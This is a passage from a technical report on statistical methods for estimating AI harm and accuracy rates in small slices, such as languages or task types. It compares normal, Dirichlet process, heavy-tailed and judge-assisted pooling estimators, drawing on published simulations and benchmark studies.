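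Slice estimates can be stable even when the clusters are not. In Lee's analysis of how smaller classes affected achievement in 79 Tennessee schools, switching from the Gamma(1, 1) prior to one that favours more clusters raised the average number of clusters from 2.0 to 4.5. Individual school estimates typically changed by only 0.009 standard deviations of achievement, although the effects varied between schools by about 0.23. The change was larger at the top of the distribution, where the 99th percentile rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Evaluators who care most about the worst slices therefore have reason to check the highest estimates under more than one prior.

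### Mammograms, heart attacks and census tables

Malec and Müller used survey answers from 1993 and 1994 to estimate the share of women in each US state who had had a mammogram in the past two years. They divided women into six groups by age and race and gave each county six random effects, one per group. The Dirichlet process mixture clustered counties on all six effects together, so a county that resembled one cluster among younger women but not among older women had to belong to a different cluster.

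The state estimates ranged from 37% to 58%, with standard errors of 2 to 6 points. They lay between the synthetic estimates, which varied too little, and the states' own sample averages, which varied too much. Nebraska and North Dakota had no respondents, so the model assigned their counties to clusters by the sequential rule, as in the language K example.

Malec and Müller also found that a single normal distribution described the estimated county effects poorly, which supports the more flexible model. But they compared that model's state estimates only with the synthetic and direct estimates. A normal random-effects model would also have produced a compromise between those two, and the study doesn't show how much worse its estimates would have been.

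In the NIMBLE example of 48 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, it made little difference whether the trials' baseline risks of a heart attack were drawn from a normal distribution or a Dirichlet process mixture. Both models give every trial its own baseline and assume that Avandia changes the log odds by the same amount in every trial. Both led to the same main conclusion, that the risk differed between the treated and control groups. The mixture had a Gamma(1, 1) prior on α and used exactly one component in most sampling rounds.

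NIMBLE's documentation attributes this to a lack of evidence against normality, which is a fair reading but doesn't show that the baselines are normal. Lee's simulations produced between one and two clusters even when there were 30 components, because the data were too noisy to separate them. The Avandia data, with their many zero counts, are noisy too. Estimates of a separate rate for every slice also depend more on the shape of the random-effects distribution than the estimate of Avandia's single shared effect does.

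Plotting the fitted random effects is a poor way to check whether the true effects are normally distributed. According to NIMBLE, fitting a normal model pushes the estimated effects towards a normal distribution, so a histogram of them can look normal even when the true effects are not.

Work at the US Census Bureau gives a stronger reason for flexibility. *Bayesian Nonparametric Multivariate Spatial Mixture Mixed Effects Models* (Janicki, Raim and colleagues, 2020) estimated the number of young children in each Minnesota county. A model with normally distributed spatial effects worked well for three age groups. But its predictions were clearly poor when the children were also divided by race, into 21 categories per county, because different racial groups had different geographic patterns. A Dirichlet process mixture allowed several patterns and predicted well. An AI evaluation could have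 the same problem if it divided its results by both language and type of harm, since the languages with the most medical errors may not be those with the most hate speech.

### Simpler alternatives

Evaluators who only want to stop a few extreme slices from distorting the pooling may not need a Dirichlet process. They could instead replace the normal distribution for the random effects with a heavy-tailed one, such as a t-distribution. Large departures are then more probable under the model, so they inflate the estimated spread less. Chakraborty and colleagues describe earlier proofs that, with suitable heavy tails, an outlying area's estimate approaches its own direct estimate while the other areas continue to pool. It is hard to choose how heavy the tails should be. Bell and Huang found that the data provide little information about this, and they tried several fixed values instead.

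Bell and Huang also warned that the right treatment of an extreme direct estimate depends on its cause. The model should rely on the slice's own data if the slice really is unusual, but on the prediction if the sample was misleading because the stated sampling variance was too small. J's sample could be misleading in this way if its three harmful responses came from near-identical prompts. Heavy-tailed random effects would then reduce the shrinkage toward the prediction that J's estimate needs.

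Chakraborty and colleagues' own proposal uses two normal curves with the same centre. Most random effects have a small variance A₁, and a minority have a larger variance A₂. The weight on a slice's own data is an average of two ordinary shrinkage weights:

q × A₁/(A₁ + d) + (1 − q) × A₂/(A₂ + d),

where q is the probability, given the slice's result, that it belongs to the narrow curve. Applied to poverty rates in 3,141 US counties, the model estimated that about 7% of counties belonged to the wide curve, whose variance was more than ten times that of the narrow one. Forty counties had a probability above 90% of belonging to it. A single normal curve had a variance of 0.0009, which was too large for most counties and far too small for the exceptions.

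Another option, described earlier for the normal model, allows a slice to have no random effect. Sugasawa and colleagues extend it to binomial counts by multiplying the beta-binomial weight n/(n + M) by the probability that the slice departs from its prediction. This works best when the covariates predict most slices well. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that with weaker covariates, nearly every slice departs a little from its prediction, so the model behaves like the Fay–Herriot model.

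Nonparametric maximum likelihood also leaves the form of G unrestricted, but puts no prior on it. The estimate is the distribution of true rates that makes the observed counts most probable. It can always be written as a list of weighted rates no longer than the number of slices. For the ten languages the list has two entries, 1.9% with a weight of 81% and 13.1% with a weight of 19%. This is almost the same as the two fixed groups above, except that both rates are estimated from the data.

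The next table compares these estimates with those from one normal curve. In the two-curve model, both curves are centred at 2%, their standard deviations are 1 and 10 percentage points, and the wide curve has a prior probability of 20%.

| Language | Direct estimate | One normal curve | Two normal curves | Nonparametric maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
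| H | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| I | 12.5% | 10.3% | 11.8% | 12.9% |
| J | 15.0% | 10.5% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

Both alternatives pool H more and J less than the single curve does. Nonparametric maximum likelihood has no α or base distribution to choose, but it treats its list of rates as exact, so intervals based on the list would be too narrow. For example, it would give J a rate of either 1.9% or 13.1%, although the higher figure comes almost entirely from 60 responses. A Dirichlet process mixture averages over many possible lists, so its intervals include some of the uncertainty about the list.

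The two-curve model puts J above I because its wide curve is centred on 2%, so I's high rate doesn't inform the estimate for J. Nonparametric maximum likelihood and the Dirichlet process mixture use I's data when estimating J's rate. That helps if the two languages have similar rates, but the counts favoured grouping them by only 2.5 to 1.

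## When the shape of the random-effects distribution matters

The flexible models estimate language J's harm rate at 12% or 13%, compared with 10.5% under one normal curve. The difference is smaller than the standard error of J's estimate, 2.9 percentage points. Whether a more complicated model is worth using depends first on what the evaluator wants to know.

### Three goals and the summaries that suit them

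An evaluator might want the harm rate of each language, a ranking of the languages, or the spread of rates across languages, such as the share with a rate above 5%. Lee, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials*, use a different measure of error for each goal:

- For individual rates, they average the squared differences between estimated and true rates.
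- For the ranking, they average the squared differences between estimated and true percentile ranks.
- For the spread, they compare two curves. G(t) is the share of slices whose true rate is at or below t, and A(t) is the estimated share. The distribution error is ∫ {A(t) − G(t)}² dt.

The pooled estimates in the earlier tables are posterior means. A posterior mean averages all the true rates a slice might have, weighted by their probability given the data. If the model is right, no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error for an individual slice. As a set, however, posterior means are too close together. Direct estimates vary around the centre with variance σ² + d, and pooling multiplies each departure from the centre by the shrinkage weight w = σ²/(σ² + d). The variance of the pooled estimates is therefore

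w²(σ² + d) = wσ²,

which is less than the true variance σ². With a weight of 0.3 and true rates that have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the pooled estimates have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and the direct estimates one of 8.2. A histogram of either set would misrepresent how much the languages differ.

Miratrix explains in *Plotting distributions of site-level impact estimates* why estimates that are good individually poorly represent the distribution of effects when taken together. Suppose ten sites in a trial have similarly large estimated effects. A few of the true effects probably are that large, but the data don't show which ones, so the model shrinks all ten estimates.

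Constrained Bayes corrects the spread by stretching the posterior means away from their average:

average + √(1 + V/v) × (posterior mean − average).

v is the variance of the posterior means across slices, and V is the average posterior variance within slices. In the ten-language example, the stretching factor is 1.12, which raises J's estimate from 10.5% to 11.3% and lowers F's from 0.6% to 0.3%. It also lowers A's from 2.0% to 1.8%, although A's 400 responses give no reason to change that estimate.

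The triple-goal method first estimates the distribution of rates across slices. For each rate t, it averages the slices' posterior probabilities of being at or below t. It then takes evenly spaced percentiles of the resulting curve, one per slice (with ten slices, the 5th, 15th and so on up to the 95th), and assigns them in order, with the highest value going to the slice with the highest expected rank. Under the normal model, J receives about 12% and I about 9%, although the model gives J only a 53% chance of having the higher rate. The lowest of the ten values is −1.2%, so for rare harms the method needs one of the count models.

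Constrained Bayes and the triple-goal method are therefore suitable for describing the whole set of slices, but not for quoting one language's harm rate. In Lee's simulations for the paper on informativeness, the posterior mean was the most accurate for individual effects in all 702 settings. Constrained Bayes had lower distribution error than the posterior mean in 694 of those settings, and the triple-goal method did in 688.

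Stretching the pooled estimates corrects their spread but cannot restore a shape that the model has removed. Miratrix simulated 100 sites of 20 to 80 students each, with normally distributed true effects that had a standard deviation of 0.19. The standard deviation was 0.34 for the raw estimates, 0.13 for the pooled ones and 0.21 for the stretched ones. When the true effects were strongly skewed, with a standard deviation of 0.21, the stretched estimates had a standard deviation of 0.26 and their histogram still looked fairly normal.

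Pooling changes a ranking only when the slices differ in precision. If the sampling variances are equal, every slice has the same weight, so the pooled estimates have the same order as the direct ones. Lee found that triple-goal estimates had 8% to 17% less ranking error than direct estimates when the variances were very unequal.

### How much the data reveal about the slices

The effect of a wrong shape also depends on how noisy the direct estimates are. Lee and colleagues summarise this with a measure called informativeness:

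I = σ²/(σ² + d̃),

where d̃ is the geometric mean of the slices' sampling variances. This is the shrinkage weight of a slice with a typical sampling variance, so it runs from 0, when the estimates are all noise, to 1, when they are exact.

For the ten languages, d̃ is about 0.00032, so with a between-slice variance of 0.002, informativeness is about 0.86. If every language had only five graded responses, d̃ would be 0.0047 and informativeness would fall to about 0.30.

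The figure of 0.86 depends heavily on the between-slice variance. The alternative moment estimate of 0.0006 would lower it to 0.66, and leaving out I and J would lower it to zero.

Informativeness also depends on the scale. In a trial of online courses for students who had failed a class, Lee obtained an informativeness of 0.63 for differences in pass rates and 0.53 for log odds ratios from the same results. The change is larger for rare harms. On the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 1 between languages, the ten-language figure is about 0.64 and the five-response figure is about 0.11.

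A geometric mean is also sensitive to a single very small value. If one language had 5,000 graded responses and the other nine had five, informativeness would rise from 0.30 to 0.46, although nine of the ten estimates would be as noisy as before. Zero counts are a worse problem because, without smoothing, F and H have a sampling variance of zero, which makes the geometric mean zero and informativeness exactly 1. Harm evaluations therefore need smoothed variances for this measure. Lee recommends also reporting the average weight and how much the weights vary. For the ten languages, the average is 0.83 and the weights range from 0.63 to 0.97.

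### The case that shape rarely matters

McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, argue that worries about assuming normally distributed random effects are often misplaced. Other statisticians had reported that an analysis could be seriously damaged when this assumption is wrong. McCulloch and Neuhaus reply that the reported damage mostly affects quantities of little interest or arises only with extreme distributions, and that some of the published results do not support the claim of serious damage.

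McCulloch and Neuhaus reply in part that a simulation meant to measure the effect of a wrong assumption has to fix the true distribution and vary the assumed one. Some critics had instead always assumed a normal distribution and varied the true one. Suppose an estimate has a standard deviation of 1 when the random effects are normal. When they are heavy-tailed, its standard deviation is 2 under the correct model and 2.1 under the normal one. The wrong assumption increases the standard deviation by 5%, but comparing 2.1 with 1 would suggest that it had doubled it. McCulloch and Neuhaus report that when they and a colleague repeated one of the critics' simulations and varied the assumed distribution, the loss of statistical power almost disappeared.

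They also modelled real data from the Heart and Estrogen Replacement Study, which followed women with heart disease. The outcome was whether each of 1,378 participants had high blood pressure at each of four visits, and each woman had her own random effect. They fitted the model four times, assuming in turn that these effects followed a normal distribution, a skewed exponential one, a flexible family called the Tukey distribution, and a distribution with only three possible values.

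| Assumed distribution | Effect of each visit | Effect of medication | Intercept | Standard deviation of women's effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.86 | −0.36 | −4.28 | 1.6 |
| Exponential | 0.84 | −0.30 | −3.96 | 1.2 |
| Three values | 0.87 | −0.37 | −4.05 | 1.3 |
| Tukey | 0.86 | −0.36 | −4.10 | 1.3 |

All figures are on the log-odds scale. The covariate effects hardly changed, even though the three-value and Tukey models fitted the data better than the normal one. This stability is the strongest part of their case, and most users of such models care mainly about covariate effects.

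Evaluators of harm rates care about other parts of the table, the intercept and the estimated spread, because the prediction for an ungraded language depends on both. The intercept moved by 0.32, which changes the odds by 38%, and the estimated spread between women was a third larger under the normal model than under the exponential one. McCulloch and Neuhaus accept that a wrong shape can bias the intercept, by 20% or more in one earlier study, and that the bias can carry over to average rates.

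The histograms of the women's predicted effects also differed. Each tended to take the shape its model had assumed, which illustrates the previous section's warning about such plots.

McCulloch and Neuhaus tested estimates of individual random effects by simulating 200 clusters with between 2 and 40 yes-or-no observations each. The true effects were strongly skewed and heavy-tailed. Compared with a model given the true shape, a model that assumed a normal distribution had a mean squared error about 5% higher with two observations per cluster and about 20% higher with the larger clusters. In practice, though, the true shape is unknown. The normal model was more accurate than a model that estimated the shape until clusters had about ten observations.

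### Why small samples hide the shape

McCulloch and Neuhaus report that the normal assumption loses more accuracy than usual when the true effects take only two values, and when effects vary greatly and clusters are large. The previous section's two-group example, with 80% of languages at a harm rate of 2% and 20% at 13%, shows why cluster size matters. The next table compares the ordinary shrinkage formula, given the correct centre and variance, with the best possible estimate for someone who knows there are exactly two rates.

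| Graded responses per language | Informativeness | Typical error, shrinkage formula | Typical error, true shape known | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points | under 1% |
| 25 | 0.56 | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | 14% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points | 79% |

With five responses per language, 97% of languages have either no harmful response or one. The best estimates of the harm rate for these two counts are 3.3% and 7.5%. The shrinkage formula gives 3.4% and 7.4%, because its estimates lie on a straight line and a straight line can pass close to any two points. With 100 responses per language, the counts spread out and the best estimates form a steep curve, near 2% for low counts and near 13% for high ones, which a straight line can't fit.

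This distribution is extreme, chosen to make knowing its shape as useful as possible. Even so, knowing the shape exactly barely helps with five responses per slice.

### The 2024 reply on prediction

Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024) report less reassuring results for individual effects in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*. They drew true effects from a mixture of two normal distributions, then compared a model that assumed a single normal distribution with one that correctly assumed a mixture of two. In the skewed design, 90% of clusters had effects near −0.28 and the other 10% had effects centred on 2.56. In the two-peaked design, half the clusters had effects below zero and half had effects above it.

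The table shows how much larger the mean squared error was under the normal model, for designs with 100 clusters.

| Data | Observations per cluster | Skewed effects | Two-peaked effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 20 | 16% smaller | 15% larger |
| Yes-or-no | 80 | 61% larger | 15% larger |
| Counts | 5 | 110% larger | 69% larger |
| Counts | 40 | 12% larger | 19% larger |

The normal model did better than the mixture in one case, where the effects were skewed and each cluster had 20 yes-or-no responses. Vu and colleagues suggest that the mixture was hard to estimate from so little data. With 200 clusters, it did no worse than the normal model.

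These results seem to conflict with those of McCulloch and Neuhaus, who found the normal model weakest in large clusters, whereas in Vu's count data it was weakest in small ones. Information per cluster explains most of the difference. An average observation in Vu's data recorded nearly two events, so even a cluster of five had eight or nine. That gives a sampling variance of about 0.12 on the log scale, compared with about 0.5 for 20 of McCulloch and Neuhaus's yes-or-no responses. The shape of the random-effects distribution matters most when a cluster has a moderate amount of information, because no model can make use of the shape with very little, and the cluster's own data are enough when there is a great deal.

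For harm rates, the number of harmful responses is a better guide than the number of responses graded. A language with 25 graded responses and a true harm rate of 2.4% has 0.6 expected harmful responses, far fewer than the smallest clusters in Vu's count data.

Vu and colleagues also found that, under both models, 95% intervals contained about 95% of the true effects on average. But the usual intervals contained fewer than 95% of the effects in the upper tail of the skewed distribution, and using the correct mixture did not fix this. An evaluator could therefore report intervals that have good average coverage but are too narrow for the most dangerous languages.

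The comparison favours flexibility more than an ordinary application would, because the flexible model started with the right number of curves, whereas a Dirichlet process mixture has to estimate the shape from the data.

### Normal and Dirichlet process priors in 1,500 settings

Lee and colleagues tested that situation directly, in simulations based on education trials that run the same experiment at many sites. They varied five factors:

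- the number of sites, from 25 to 300
- the average number of students per site, from 10 to 160
- how unequal the sites were in size
- the standard deviation of the true effects, from 0.05 to 0.25
- the shape of the true distribution, which was normal, a mixture of two normal curves, or skewed with a long tail.

This gave 1,500 settings with 100 simulated datasets each, and informativeness ranged from 0.01 to 0.71. They fitted a normal model and two Dirichlet process models to every dataset. In one Dirichlet process model, the expected number of clusters under the prior was about one for every ten sites. The other had a diffuse prior, under which the expected number was much higher. They then calculated posterior means, constrained Bayes estimates and triple-goal estimates from each model, which made nine methods.

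For individual effects, the posterior mean was always the best summary. The choice of prior made little difference, though the Dirichlet process prior with a small expected number of clusters tended to have the smallest error once informativeness exceeded about 0.44.

Neither the prior nor the summary appreciably affected rankings. Rankings became more accurate only when sites were larger or when their true effects differed more.

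Both choices mattered for the spread, and the benefit of a Dirichlet process depended on the number of sites. With 300 sites, it clearly beat the normal model once informativeness exceeded about 0.20, and with 75 or 100 sites, once it exceeded about 0.40. With 25 sites, it never did significantly better, even at an informativeness of 0.71.

The next table shows how error changed in three of their settings when the Dirichlet process prior with few expected clusters replaced the normal prior. In all three, the true effects came from a two-curve mixture. The last column uses the best summary for each prior.

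| Sites | Students per site | Informativeness | Typical error of individual effects | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 0.56 | 4% lower | 65% lower |
| 300 | 10 | 0.14 | 1% higher | 21% lower |
| 50 | 160 | 0.09 | 1% lower | 22% higher |

The large gain is in the top row, and Lee and colleagues could not find a real education trial with that much information. With 50 sites, they treat the choice of prior as unimportant if the summary suits the goal.

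With 300 sites and 10 students at each, the choice of summary mattered more than the choice of prior. Constrained Bayes or triple-goal estimates had less than half the distribution error of the posterior means under both priors in the table, but their errors for individual effects were at least 16% larger. The diffuse Dirichlet process prior did badly because it shrank the noisy estimates too little, and spreading them out increased the distribution error.

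Many observations per site do not guarantee high informativeness. Lee and colleagues analysed a Colombian trial of payments for school attendance, with 38 sites averaging 171 students each. Informativeness was 0.04 for enrolment and 0.06 for graduation, both yes-or-no outcomes, because the true effects hardly seemed to differ between sites. The diffuse prior preserved several extreme site estimates that the other models shrank. A simulation built to resemble this trial favoured the normal model, using posterior means for individual effects and triple-goal estimates for their spread.

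These thresholds are only rough guides for harm rates, because the simulations assumed normal errors with known variances, and rare harm counts do not meet that assumption. The simulations also assumed that a site's size was unrelated to its true effect, but in an AI evaluation, the languages with the fewest graded responses may also be the least safe.

### What changes with the concentration prior

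The previous section used Lee's 2026 simulations to show how unreliable cluster counts can be. The simulations also measured the accuracy of the estimated site effects. Each dataset had 100 sites whose true effects came from 5, 10 or 30 components, with informativeness of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Lee fitted the same Dirichlet process mixture under five priors for the concentration parameter.

At an informativeness of 0.2, changing the prior hardly affected the individual estimates. The typical site error was only 0.6% to 1.2% larger under the least accurate prior than under the most accurate one. For the distribution error, the gap was 2% to 7%. The average number of clusters varied far more, from 1.5 to 25, when there were 30 true components.

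The choice of prior also affected the upper tail more than the middle. Switching from the Gamma(1, 1) default to Lee's compromise prior moved the estimated median effect by 0.002 to 0.004 on average and the 99th percentile by 0.025 to 0.037, in data where the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.25. At an informativeness of 0.8, the 99th percentile moved by only 0.003 to 0.004.

The compromise prior allowed more clusters, but this did not improve estimates of the upper tail, where an evaluation's worst slices would fall. At informativeness levels of 0.2 and 0.5, both priors overestimated the 99th percentile on average, and the compromise prior had the larger typical error in all six designs.

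More precise data reduced error much more than any prior did. As informativeness rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the typical site error fell by about half and the distribution error fell by 66% to 81%.

These simulations compare five models with Dirichlet process priors and include none with a normal prior. The small differences in site error show that the concentration prior has little effect on individual estimates, but they do not show that a Dirichlet process improves on a normal model.

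Other modelling choices can matter more than the choice between these two priors. In the Tennessee class-size data, 95% intervals for the same three schools excluded zero under both the default and the compromise prior. When Lee calculated the schools' estimates and standard errors with another standard method that ignores the grouping of students into classrooms, the number of such schools rose to 22. The equivalent choice for harm rates is how to set the sampling variances, which moved J's estimate by several points in the earlier example.

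### When a nonparametric prior is worth using

The simulations suggest three conditions for relying on a Dirichlet process mixture, and the arithmetic of yes-or-no grades adds a fourth.

1. The question depends on the shape, for example because the evaluator wants the share of slices above some harm rate. If the goal is a ranking, the extra flexibility has no demonstrated benefit. For individual rates the benefit is small unless the slices form well-separated groups and the data are precise.
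2. Informativeness is above about 0.4, or above about 0.2 with hundreds of slices.
3. There are at least about 75 slices. Lee and colleagues found no significant gain at 25, and a rare group needs enough members to be visible. If 20% of languages belong to a dangerous group, a set of ten has an 11% chance of containing none of them.
4. Enough slices have several harmful responses.

The fourth condition follows from the binomial formula given earlier. Multiplying out pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ gives powers of p no higher than n, so the data depend on the distribution of true rates only through the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. With five responses per slice, even a million slices can't distinguish two distributions that agree on the first five averages. Lee similarly notes that a 13-word vocabulary checklist gives only partial information about the distribution of ability.

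For rare harms the practical limit is lower still, because even the evidence of spread comes from slices with two or more harmful responses. In the two-group example with five responses per slice, only about 3% of slices would have two or more.

For the ten languages, informativeness is 0.86 on the harm-rate scale, which passes the test, though it would be 0.64 on the log-odds scale. Ten slices are far too few to pass, and only five of the languages have more than one harmful response. Any estimate of the share of dangerous languages in a wider population would be little more than a guess.

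There is still reason to doubt a single normal curve, because even after pooling under the normal model, eight estimates lie between 0.6% and 2.6% and the other two are above 10%. Vu and colleagues advise reconsidering the normal assumption when a normal model's predictions are clearly non-normal.

A Dirichlet process mixture is therefore reasonable as a second analysis of these languages, but not as the only one. An evaluator could use a count model with a beta or normal linking distribution as the main analysis, then refit it with a mixture or heavy-tailed distribution and report how much the estimates for H, I and J change. If a decision about J depends on whether its rate is 10% or 13%, the data are insufficient to make that decision under any of these models.

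With five responses per slice and only ten slices, the informativeness is too low and there are too few slices to estimate the shape of the distribution. With 300 slices, an informativeness of 0.30 would pass the threshold from the education simulations, but those used estimates with normal errors. On the log-odds scale, the informativeness is 0.11, and the counts would contain almost no evidence about the shape beyond its centre and spread. A Dirichlet process would then mostly reproduce its prior assumptions, including the evaluator's choice of concentration parameter. A beta-binomial model requires less information from the data, with posterior means for individual rates and constrained Bayes or triple-goal estimates for the spread.

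Grading more responses would help more than changing the prior. If the between-slice variance is 0.002, ten responses per slice would raise informativeness to 0.46. If it is 0.0006, reaching 0.44 would take about 31 responses per slice.

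## What pooling has achieved on AI benchmarks and user traffic

Researchers have tested partial pooling on real AI evaluations by hiding most of the grades. They start with a dataset in which every response has a grade and treat each slice's average over the whole dataset as its true rate. They then draw many small samples, estimate the slice rates from each sample, and measure how far the estimates are from those true rates. Unlike a simulation, this design keeps the real differences between slices.

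Fogliato and colleagues ran an early test of pooling in 2024, with four small language models and more than a dozen question sets. Each slice was one model's answers on one topic. They predicted each slice's accuracy with a machine-learning regression, then combined the prediction with the direct estimate using the Fay–Herriot weight. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower on average than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression alone. The improvement was small for large slices. On BIG-bench tasks with written answers, pooling had a higher mean squared error than the direct estimates (0.0016 against 0.0010).

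Topic features contributed little to these gains. The regression lost the most accuracy when Fogliato and colleagues removed the indicators for each language model and the models' own confidence scores. Its predictions for a given model were similar across topics, so the method mostly pulled each topic's estimate towards that model's average. This is close to pooling without covariates, and it works well only if a model is about equally accurate on every topic.

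### Groups defined by several attributes

Slices often combine attributes, such as race, age and gender. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses records of diabetes patients and a model that predicts which of them will return to hospital within 30 days. Four racial groups, four age bands and two genders gave 32 slices. In a sample of 5,000 patients, nearly half the slices had fewer than 25 people, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

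Their method fits one regression to all 32 direct estimates. The features are the separate attributes, some clinical averages, and an indicator for each individual slice. The regression minimises

Σ (prediction − direct estimate)²/(sampling variance) + c × Σ |coefficient|.

When the penalty weight c is zero, the slice indicators let the regression reproduce every direct estimate. As c grows, the coefficients shrink to zero and every slice gets the same average. Cross-validation sets c between these extremes. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then use data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It departs from what those attributes predict only if the slice's own data improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

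Over 20 samples, this regression was much more accurate than the direct estimates, especially in small slices. But James–Stein shrinkage and a simple empirical Bayes method, neither of which used the attributes, performed about as well. The regression tended to be best in slices of 25 or fewer, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in larger ones. The regression's main advantage was its intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones and had close to the stated coverage.

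One of the six outcomes, the false negative rate, resembles a harm rate. It is the share of returning patients whom the model had failed to flag. Statistical tests detected no differences in this rate between slices, but Herlihy and colleagues caution that the samples were too small for a conclusion, so the result is not evidence that the model served every group equally well.

### HiBayES and its nested models

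The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework pools along the structure of an evaluation. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. They use nested effects on the log-odds scale, like those described earlier for a taxonomy, with each benchmark inside a domain (coding or reasoning) and each domain inside a language model. Each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 questions, so there was little noise for pooling to remove. They acknowledge in a summary on the institute's website that the nested model gave differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests.

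One low-data example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with 10 attempts per task. Agents usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty and o1's on all but the hardest tasks. The example shows that evaluators can fit such a model to sparse data. It doesn't show that the model's estimates are more accurate than direct ones, because the true success rates are unknown.

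HiBayES can also change what an overall score measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the HiBayES overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. The two figures measure different things, although Luettgau and colleagues describe the higher one as an overestimate. For harm rates, the average over all the data would be the rate across all traffic, and the HiBayES estimate would be the rate in a typical language.

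Anyone applying HiBayES to small harm slices should check two of its choices. The first is the prior on the spread between slices. In the two-model example, this prior puts 95% probability on a spread below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If the median harm rate were 2%, a spread of 0.2 would put the harm rates of 95% of languages between 1.4% and 2.9%. Language J, with 3 harmful responses in 20, would then get an estimate only just above 2%. A few dozen responses may not be enough to outweigh such a prior, although thousands of questions can be.

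The other is a rule for deciding that two rates are equal. Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent when the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Under the earlier beta-binomial model, language H's interval runs from 0% to 4.4% and contains A's, which runs from roughly 1% to 3.5%. The two languages would count as equally safe under this rule, although H's interval is wide only because H has just 25 graded responses. A better test would check whether the interval for the difference between the two rates excludes every difference large enough to matter.

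### Using a judge's scores in the direct estimate

AI evaluators often have a resource that survey statisticians lack, an automated judge that can cheaply score every response. The judge's average score is a poor estimate of the harm rate if the judge is biased, but a small graded sample can correct it. This idea is known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference. Kawano and colleagues explain that it is equivalent to the "difference estimator" from survey sampling:

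direct estimate + (average score of all responses − average score of graded responses).

Suppose the judge flags 10% of all responses in language J but 20% of the graded ones (4 of 20). The graded sample evidently contained more suspicious responses than usual, so the estimate falls from 15% to 15% + (10% − 20%) = 5%. Under random sampling, the correction is zero on average no matter how accurate the judge is, so it introduces no bias.

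A poor judge can still add noise. The tuned version therefore multiplies the correction by a number λ:

direct estimate + λ × (average score of all responses − average score of graded responses).

With λ = 0.5, J's estimate would be 10%. The best λ is the slope from regressing grades on scores, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. Survey statisticians call the resulting estimator a generalized regression estimator. If a judge's scores are unrelated to the grades, λ is near zero and the direct estimate barely changes.

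*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that with the best λ, the sampling variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the direct estimate, where ρ is the correlation between scores and grades within the slice. A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces the variance by 36%. The estimate still depends on the slice's own graded responses, so it remains noisy if there are only 20.

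### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano and colleagues combine the tuned estimate with pooling in a method called prediction-powered smoothing. It puts each slice's tuned estimate and its sampling variance into a Fay–Herriot model in place of the direct estimate. The judge's scores for individual responses reduce the sampling variance d, and the slice's average score is a covariate that improves the prediction towards which the model pulls the estimate. In small slices the covariate can matter more than the reduction in variance. A further version adds the nested taxonomy effects described earlier.

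One test of these methods estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on each of 34 task types, which together contained 9,324 questions from five benchmarks. Each of the 100 trials sampled 10% of the questions in every task type, about 27 per type.

Kawano and colleagues used the results of earlier models on the same questions in place of a judge. The three auxiliary scores were whether a model specialised in mathematics had answered correctly, whether a small general-purpose model had, and the question's difficulty, measured as the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. Their correlations with phi-4's results were 0.31, 0.33 and 0.61, respectively. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points as the researchers add each part of the method.

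| Estimator | Mathematics model | General-purpose model | Question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| Pooling with no covariates | 8.04 | 8.04 | 8.04 |
| Also use scores in the direct estimate | 7.82 | 7.97 | 7.22 |
| Also use the slice's average score as a covariate | 7.53 | 7.14 | 6.06 |
| Also use the taxonomy | 7.20 | 7.02 | 5.94 |

Pooling with no covariates reduced the error by only 2%, while the full method with question difficulty reduced it by 27%. The full method's error was 5.94 points, close to the 5.55 points that direct estimates achieved with twice as many graded questions. Every estimator in the study had coverage between 93% and 95% at this sample size.

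Plain pooling apparently did so little because phi-4's accuracy varied widely between task types, which ranged from advanced mathematics to following instructions. The overall average was therefore a poor guide to any one of them. A 2% reduction in the typical error is a 4% reduction in squared error, which in the shrinkage formula corresponds to a weight of about 0.96 on the slice's own data. The method for setting d may also have limited the improvement. Kawano and colleagues calculated each sampling variance from the slice's own grades, which, as the earlier examples showed, makes the weights unreliable in small slices.

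Tuning λ was essential when the auxiliary score was weak. With λ fixed at 1, adding either single model's answers raised the error from the direct estimate's 8.2 points to about 10.5. Tuning reduced λ to about a third and kept the error close to 8.2 points.

The two single models' scores correlated almost equally with phi-4's results on individual questions, yet the general-purpose model's slice averages were much more useful as covariates. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on instruction-following, so its averages misrepresented how phi-4's accuracy varied between task types. The taxonomy corrected much of this error by giving each benchmark its own effect. Kawano and colleagues expect the same problem with automated judges. A judge that is strict in some languages and lenient in others could score individual responses fairly well and still be a poor covariate.

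### Satisfaction in 63 slices of conversations

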